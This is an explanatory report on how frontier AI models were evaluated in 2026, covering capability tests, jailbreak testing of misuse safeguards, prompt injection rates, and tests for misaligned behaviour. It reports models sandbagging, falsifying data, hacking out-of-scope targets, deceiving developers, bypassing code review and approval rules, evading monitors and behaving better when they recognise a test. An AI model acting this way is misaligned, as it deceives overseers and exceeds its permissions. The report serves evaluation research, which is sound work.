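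A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability if the test was likely to reveal that ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that the test would reveal it nine times out of ten if so. If the model fails, that chance drops to about 9%. If the test would reveal the ability only half the time, the chance drops only to about 33%. Running the test again helps if the model failed by chance, but not if it lacked a tool that a real attacker would have given it.

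Supporting software can greatly improve a model's performance on a test. In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen published a test of 18 models against a defended network. Each model had its own attacking computer and issued commands one at a time, with no special tools. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. Booz Allen then gave the model that had ranked 15th a cheap attack harness (software that supports the model during the attack), and that model matched Mythos. This was only one model with one harness, but an evaluator who had relied on the first ranking would have placed that model far below the danger level, and the error would have come from the elicitation rather than from too few runs.

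This kind of gap can open after testing ends. The Forum warns that outsiders often improve their techniques rapidly once a model is public, so they may elicit abilities months later that nobody could at launch. It suggests that evaluators leave a margin for this or give their results an expiry date.

Further training can also change a model's test results. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports a retest of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network. A newer checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier one. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able checkpoints could differ at least this much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts,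 which no earlier model had done.

GPT-6 Astra is a more consequential example. Around its release in September 2026, the security company Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the abilities it observed were not enough to successfully attack fully hardened targets. Three months later, the UK institute published a different result.

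### The Zero Energy range

The institute had needed a harder test since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. That range imitates a small, weakly defended network, and its builders planted a route for the attacker to find. The institute built a series of harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does commercially sensitive research. It has stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model has to find a way in that the builders did not intend.

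AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range without human help in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The range had taken five months to build. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

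Twelve runs are enough here because the model succeeded every time. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 independent runs give 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 78% under the conditions of the test.

Those conditions favoured the attacker, because the safeguards against hacking were off and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports a set-up error that gave the model extra access at the start. The result therefore shows that the Astra models can take control of this network from that starting point. It is weaker evidence that they could do so from the intended starting point, and it doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The error matters less for the comparison between generations, provided that Sol had the same extra access.

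Settling the doubt about the error would take a dozen new runs, which would cost about $2,000 at the median price and could run at the same time. Adding human defenders would take much longer.

The September and December findings may not contradict each other, because Irregular and the UK institute built different targets and the extra access may have mattered. Irregular accurately reported what its testers saw, but anyone who took that as a limit on GPT-6 Astra's ability would have had to revise that view within three months.

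### When models outgrow the tasks

METR measures ability by how long a task takes a person. Its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and record how long the successful attempts take. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve, which in simplified form is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* determines how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, and the model itself usually works several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon can have different chances of success at different two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and it solved about a third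 of the tasks of roughly that length every time, another third never, and the rest some of the time.

The estimate depends on the tasks as well as the model. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed.

A more serious problem arises when the model solves nearly every task. Without failures, the curve cannot show where success drops to one half, so a horizon of 30 hours may fit the data about as well as one of 300. METR (2026) reported in March that its set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and the 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

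The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's January update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so an error of that size equals about three and a half months of progress. That may not matter for a forecast over several years, but it matters a great deal for judging whether this month's model has crossed a threshold.

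In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but could not get one. METR would have had to build more hard tasks to get a bound from testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

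By September, METR (2026) was relying even more on evidence from the developer. It had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, but its own tests only supplemented what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, again based mainly on one test and information from Anthropic. It thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but it was uncertain about this. An evaluator whose tasks are too easy has to rely more on the developer, so its conclusions become less independent as models become more capable.

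Deeper access can partly make up for this, but it takes longer. METR spent a few months on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much more internal information. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that estimate.

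METR has since made its tasks harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates the measure and warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This suggests that people will remain the bottleneck in building tests for some time.

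Models have also reached or come close to the maximum score on other benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. A perfect score sets only a lower bound on the model's ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder, or Astra may have seen the old ones in training. Someone has to keep rebuilding a test like this so that its flaws stay recent.

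High benchmark scores can also overstate practical ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of many benchmarks. This gives safety evaluators little reassurance, since an attacker may need only one success.

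### Deliberate underperformance

So far we have assumed that the model tries to do well. A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would have a reason to do this if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions or further training.

OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations when instructed to, without being detected even by monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI reported no evidence that Astra does this without being told to, but given these results, the company would probably not notice if it did. A weak performance looks much the same whether the model is unable to do better or is underperforming deliberately, and Astra's written reasoning reveals less than that of earlier models.

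Even a modest suspicion of sandbagging limits what a negative result can show. Suspicion would change the result for the evaluator who started at even odds with a test that works nine times out of ten. If there is a 20% chance that a capable model would hide its ability, a failed test leaves about a 22% chance that the model has the ability, instead of 9%. A perfect test would still leave about a 17% chance, and repeating it would not lower that figure if the model underperforms consistently. The evaluator would need some other reason to believe that the model was trying.

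One partial check is to compare the score with predictions from earlier checkpoints and related tests. The Forum recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores, which may mean that the model is underperforming or that the test is broken. This check works best for a sudden drop in one area and would be less useful against a model that had held back consistently throughout training. Holding back can only lower a score, so it doesn't cast doubt on successes such as breaking into Zero Energy.

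### Acting without a precise measurement

Developers can reply that a safe decision doesn't require a precise measurement. If a model fails at the first steps of an attack even with strong elicitation, a rough test is enough to show that it is far from completing the whole attack. This margin has to be wide enough to cover errors in the test and improvements in technique after release. The Booz Allen result suggests that it may need to be very wide, and a frontier model may have no margin at all.

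In that case the developer can treat the threshold as crossed. OpenAI did this with Astra on 6 August 2026, four weeks before release. After a few days of internal evaluations, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability, and it acted without waiting to establish that Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all use of the model as an agent, including in training, and announced the decision the next day.

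OpenAI later classified Astra as Critical outright, and in December the UK institute judged that the Zero Energy result supported this. Waiting for that result before tightening its controls would have delayed OpenAI by almost four months. If the suspicion had been wrong, the company would have lost some research time and put stronger safeguards on a model that didn't need them.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a similar precaution. One of its thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects such an acceleration. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. It could therefore act without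 first settling the disputes over how to measure the acceleration.

A developer that concedes one threshold as a precaution still needs negative findings to argue that its model is below any higher one. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic conceded the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for new weapons, so its case on new weapons still depends on how hard testers have looked for that capability. Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, the case for releasing it depends on whether the safeguards work.

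## Tests of whether safeguards against misuse hold

Developers use several safeguards at once because they expect each one to fail sometimes. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with four main safeguards against hacking. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also filtered conversations in two stages, with a fast classifier picking out anything related to hacking and a second model judging those passages and blocking dangerous answers. OpenAI monitored accounts for suspicious patterns and could restrict or ban them, and it offered the riskiest kinds of help only to vetted security professionals. When the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a hacking request, they pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests.

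A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Testers usually attack all the automatic layers together, because one layer may catch what another misses. In tests of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, for example, persistent experts got the model to give forbidden help, but the filter caught the high-priority cases.

Many jailbreaks unlock only one answer. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious hacking operation takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for every exchange would spend far more effort and get worse results.

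### Why testers count hours

So far, testers who looked hard enough have nearly always found a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says the institute had found one for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' forbidden answers were almost as accurate as those from similar models with no safeguards. Testing only whether a universal jailbreak exists would therefore give the same result for almost every model.

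The time an expert needs to find the first one varies much more, and testers can often measure it in a short testing period. It also reflects what safeguards can realistically do, which is make misuse slower and more expensive. The institute argues that even a delay helps, because defenders can prepare before the same ability becomes cheap and widely available in other models.

The time it takes to find a jailbreak is a crude measure, since it usually comes from one search by one team, and a luckier or more skilled team might have finished sooner. It also depends on what the testers can see. Some get "grey-box" access, which shows them information hidden from ordinary users, such as why a filter blocked a request. Someone without that access would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak.

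### The repair that nobody outside could verify

The UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking before release and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

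OpenAI had also hired outside experts to attack the safeguards. It reports that later versions resisted attacks that had worked earlier, and that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from these campaigns. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, but accepted that the repaired safeguards might be robust and that account monitoring gave some extra protection.

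Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, it shows only that the jailbreaks from earlier campaigns no longer work. It doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one, which is what the institute had been testing. The six-hour figure doesn't show this either, because it describes safeguards that OpenAI had changed by launch. With those changes, finding a new jailbreak may take sixty hours or still take six.

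Testing therefore has to start again after each repair, and a good repair takes longer to test than a bad one. A tester can learn within a day that a new jailbreak takes six hours to find, but to show that it takes more than sixty hours, someone has to spend sixty hours trying and fail. When testing and repair continue until launch, testers have had the least time to attack the last repair.

OpenAI arranged more rounds of testing for its next model, GPT-5.6, in the summer of 2026. The UK institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

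OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, about a month of work for 1,000 chips, on an automated search for jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark when using the best jailbreak found and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the original safeguards on, the model solved 10% of the tasks using the jailbreak. After repairs it solved none, but that result doesn't show whether the repaired safeguards would stop other attacks.

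### How the effort has changed

The UK institute's published results cover two years of rapid work on safeguards.

| System | Kind of misuse | Expert effort to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round |

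The first two rows show a roughly fortyfold increase in effort. Part of the increase arose because the institute's expert broke the first system with a publicly known weakness, whereas the second required a new jailbreak.

The 2026 results don't continue this trend, but they concern hacking rather than biology, so they don't show that it stopped. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that biological misuse took about 5 hours to unlock and other harmful content about 10 minutes. Hacking is hard to filter because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. On OpenAI's own difficult test examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases but only 80.6% of the hacking ones.

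The institute attributes the improvements mainly to developers' effort on safeguards. It found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so a more capable model is not necessarily better protected. Models with downloadable weights are much easier to misuse, because anyone can cheaply train away the refusals and leave out the filters. The developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

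Other testers measure the effort in money. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that would cost an attacker less than an estimated $14,000. Costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break.

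Differences in test conditions may explain why this result for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to conflict with the UK institute's. The institute had grey-box access, including the filter's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and OpenAI kept repairing the safeguards between rounds. A jailbreak that took the institute several hours with this access might well cost an outsider more than $14,000, which would pay for 70 hours of expert work at an assumed $200 an hour. That price would put off many casual attackers, but not a criminal group that expected to earn millions.

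### Fixed tests and repeated attempts

Evaluators can test refusals much faster with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI had other AI models write such prompts and tested GPT-6 Astra on them without the filters and other safeguards in the released product. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts about severe biological harm, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts about hacking, compared with 59.0% for Sol.

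These figures exaggerate the improvement in Astra's resistance in everyday use, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. About one in twelve hacking prompts still got past Astra's refusals.

A fixed prompt also can't be adapted when the model refuses, so OpenAI ran a second test in which automated attackers conversed with Astra and changed their strategy according to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt, so it is less likely to pass when the attacker gets more attempts, even if a single attempt rarely works. OpenAI plots the pass rate against the number of attempts and reports that Astra did better than earlier models.

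OpenAI gives figures for a related attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks against Astra with its safeguards on. The attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases on average, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. An attacker with 100 attempts would then succeed about 45% of the time. But if a few weak scenarios accounted for all the successes, the rate would stay near 8.5% even with 100 attempts. The true rate for 100 attempts is probably between the two. An attacker who learned from each failure could do better than either estimate.

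Account monitoring helps limit the number of attempts. If OpenAI bans an account after a few suspicious requests, the attacker has to open another one or work more slowly. A test that allows unlimited attempts from one account therefore underestimates how hard a real attack is, though by less if the attacker has many accounts.

### What a few weeks can show

A developer can check within weeks whether old attacks still work. OpenAI reran earlier jailbreaks against Astra's complete safeguards and found no significant loss of protection. None of the previously reported hacking jailbreaks led to a working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark. OpenAI also searched for new methods and found further jailbreaks, which it then took steps to block. Four private red-teaming companies with grey-box access found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

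A short test can also measure how often stronger safeguards refuse legitimate requests. A developer could block every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a result on attacks means little without a result on ordinary requests. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biological requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but answered only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

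With enough expert time, testers can also estimate the minimum effort a new attack requires, as FAR.AI did. But they cannot show in a few weeks that the safeguards will withstand people who have months to attack them and share what they find. A universal jailbreak may take days to find but only minutes to reuse once someone publishes it. New methods can also make it easier to attack models that are already in use. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

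Anthropic's draft scale rates hacking jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain them. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero on the last criterion, while a public one gets the full score. A jailbreak's severity rating can therefore rise as soon as someone publishes it, even if the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

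### Testing after release

The release of Claude Fable 5 showed how quickly outsiders can find a weakness that testing before release missed. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, after doubling the number of staff working on its safeguards in the month before launch. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify software flaws that its filters should have stopped it from looking for, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality quickly enough.

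Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, an outside check that GPT-5.5's final safeguards had not had at launch. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after users had been without the model for almost three weeks.

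Developers also invite the public to look for jailbreaks. OpenAI launched a bug bounty that pays people for reporting universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for security researchers. Such programmes bring in people with different skills and can continue for months after the official testers have finished.

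These tests are better at finding weaknesses than at showing that none remain. If nobody reports a universal jailbreak in three months, the safeguards may be strong, few people may have tried, or someone may have found one and sold it. The developer can't tell which is true without knowing how much skilled effort went into the search. Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 has the same problem.

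Paid teams that return at regular intervals and record their hours would show more clearly whether safeguards hold, especially if they attack the version people are using. OpenAI says it continues testing after release and keeps a team ready to respond to new jailbreaks. Test results stay current only if someone repeats the tests whenever the developer changes the safeguards or a better method of attack appears.

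## Tests of how the model behaves

A model can do harm that nobody asked for, such as breaking into a computer to finish a task or lying about work it hasn't done. Researchers call this misaligned behaviour, because it conflicts with what the model's developers and users want. Filters that look for malicious users, such as people trying to jailbreak the model, may miss it, so evaluators test for it separately. They invent situations where misbehaving would help the model reach a goal, let another model probe the new one in hundreds of situations, or rerun past work with the new model to see what it does.

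### Scenarios with a temptation

In a constructed scenario, the evaluator gives the model a task along with an improper way to succeed at it. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives early examples. GPT-5 submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations, and used tools it had promised never to use. It also deliberately underperformed in some tests to keep its abilities.

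OpenAI built a scenario like this after its models broke into Hugging Face. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and hid a second answer in the software that runs the exercise. Reaching it required real hacking outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI found similar differences in other scenarios. All of these tests ran without the safeguards that normally surround the models.

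| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the hidden target in ExploitGym | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for AI agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised or damaging outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
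| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests in the table after Astra had finished training, so the model cannot have practised on them.

Astra sometimes attacks targets it should leave alone. It did so in 12% of runs of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, in which earlier attempts at the problem had failed, when the instructions did not make clear whether the internet was in bounds. The rate was 0.4% when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's methods included writing malicious code for an outside open-source project, inventing identities to deceive the project's developers, and making honest contributions first to win their trust.

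In a subset of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its written reasoning every time, so it had not simply overlooked what was allowed. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising them as automated.

OpenAI's ExploitGym test and the institute's test both put a forbidden target within reach of a model that was stuck on a hard hacking problem. Astra never attacked the target in OpenAI's test, but it did in 12% of runs in the institute's. An evaluator with time for only OpenAI's test would have wrongly concluded that Astra leaves such targets alone. OpenAI warns that its test covers just two hidden targets and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

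The UK AI Security Institute also uses a simulated AI company to test whether models sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage by Astra. It also gave some earlier models a harder version of the test, in which the sabotage is already under way when the model takes over. None of those models had started sabotage unprompted, but in the harder version Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

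An evaluator can rerun existing scenarios within days, as Apollo Research did with Astra. New scenarios take longer, but OpenAI built its ExploitGym test after the July break-in and published the results on 3 September, at most about two months later. Thinking of the right scenario is the slow part, and the break-in had given OpenAI the idea for this one.

### Automated audits

Anthropic covers many more situations with its automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the version used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model tries to bring out bad behaviour in the model being tested, called the target. The investigator can write the target's standing instructions, play the user, make up tool results, write part of the target's replies, and go back to try a different approach.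 A separate judge model then scores the target's behaviour on about 30 dimensions, such as honesty.

Once people have written the scenarios, repeating the audit on a new model mostly takes computing power. If each session lasted two hours (an invented figure) and Anthropic ran 100 at a time, all 2,300 sessions would take 46 hours.

This makes it practical to compare each new model with earlier ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well as Claude Opus 4.8. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had surpassed both, with its best audit results so far. In September, it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had regressed slightly in overall misaligned behaviour. A developer can therefore learn before release that a new model behaves slightly worse overall than an older one.

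However, an overall score can hide a serious problem in one kind of situation. Suppose ten of the 1,150 scenarios involve hacking, and each scenario is run in two sessions. If a new model misbehaves in a fifth of its hacking sessions and the old model never did, that adds only four bad sessions out of 2,300.

Mythos 5 had a problem of this kind during hacking exercises that the UK institute reported on in August 2026. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice, and the safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The June judgement that the model behaved much like Opus 4.8 would not have led anyone to expect this behaviour.

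Explaining misbehaviour also takes much longer than counting it. Anthropic published its analysis of those nine runs on 23 October, more than eleven weeks after the institute's report. An automated audit can produce 2,300 transcripts in days, but nobody could study each of them that closely before a release.

The judge model can be wrong, and so can the people who check its work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described testing Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating just after its release in November. The automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first thought the grader was mistaken. On closer inspection, peralice found that the numbers Fable said it had used were slightly different from the ones in its code, and that the difference mattered.

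### Rerunning past work

Scenarios and audits show what a model does in situations that someone thought to invent, but not how often those situations come up. By June 2026, OpenAI's safety reviews included deployment simulation, which is used to estimate how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, according to the company's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

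The evaluator takes a random sample of past conversations between users and an older model, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and looks for new kinds. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release, which the developer can later check by grading real conversations in the same way.

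In July 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how well this worked for four GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They looked at 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. OpenAI's older tests use difficult prompts that have caused trouble before, and cover only forbidden content. In the 13 cases where the real rate of such content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, while the older tests did so in 7, about as many as guessing would.

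The simulation was less good at predicting the rates themselves. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate did change.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in how tools responded. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the environment, so better engineering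 could fix much of the problem.

Tools matter even more for a coding agent because it runs commands and reads files, and each step depends on the result of the last. The 54,218 staff tasks that OpenAI reran with Astra came from Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI chose tasks where it could recover the conversation and the state of the files. Another model supplied the tool responses and could run code in the reconstructed workspace to make them more accurate. Sol and Astra each took the next turn in every task.

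The monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 it raised for Sol. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. In one flagged task, a rule allowed only reviewed code to go live, and Astra rewrote the script to make an exception for the user's unreviewed code. In another, the software blocked Astra from adding test users, so Astra used an administrator's connection to write them directly into the database. In a third, Astra set up a helper to run hourly, gave it every available permission and turned off the requirement for approval. Less serious flags, at level 1 or 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra.

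How far these numbers can be trusted depends on how realistic the simulation was. To test this, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of runs, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked it to pick the real one. Sol wrongly picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time. It would have done so 50% of the time if the two had been indistinguishable, so the simulation was good but not perfect. A more capable judge, such as Astra, might have found more flaws.

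A more serious reason for doubt is that the monitor judged misbehaviour by the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra often writes less reasoning than Sol and leaves out evidence that a monitor needs. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This would explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught Astra's serious actions at less than half the rate it caught Sol's. That seems unlikely for openly destructive actions, which a monitor can usually recognise without the reasoning, but more plausible for subtle ones.

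The forecast can be ready in days if the simulator works and the old conversations are on file. Validating it takes longer, because the developer has to release the model and collect new conversations. If the coding forecasts are off by up to a factor of five, Astra's rate of serious flags in real use could be between about 13 and 310 per 100,000 tasks. That range is much wider than the statistical uncertainty from counting 34 flags.

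Outside evaluators cannot see a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats. They found that the forecasts were weaker but still informative. With public chats, an outsider with a short testing window could make a rough forecast for several companies' models.

### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. At a very high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed this in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

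Apollo looked for deception and sabotage in six environments. In the labelling task, Astra rarely falsified data, although it sometimes repeated its false claims when questioned. Because awareness was so common and Apollo had so little time, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

A simple model shows how awareness can undermine a clean result. Suppose a model misbehaves at some rate *p* when it thinks its work is real, but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *a* of the test runs. The evaluator then sees a rate of only *p* × (1 − *a*). If there are no failures in *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on *p* is no longer 3/*n* but

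3 / (*n* × (1 − *a*)).

Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 labelling runs, which gave a bound of 0.015%. If Astra recognised the test in half of those runs, the bound doubles to 0.03%. If it recognised the test in 99% of them, the bound is 1.5%, a hundred times the original figure. The evaluator doesn't know this fraction, *a*, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

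On the same assumption, a model that misbehaves in 12% of test runs would misbehave at least as often in real work. But the assumption may be wrong. The UK institute could not rule out that Astra attacked outside targets only because it thought they were fake, and if so, the 12% would be much less alarming.

Even then, the attacks would be a concern, because they show that Astra can carry them out and will do so in some circumstances, and a model can be mistaken about whether its surroundings are real. The institute points out that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises offers little reassurance, because the model could still behave in almost any way outside the test.

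An evaluator can tell a model that it is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. peralice did this in one environment where the model could cheat, by adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). A test that Fable 5.2 recognised would therefore have understated its cheating rate in this environment by a factor of about five. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a developer could run the same comparison across hundreds of scenarios.

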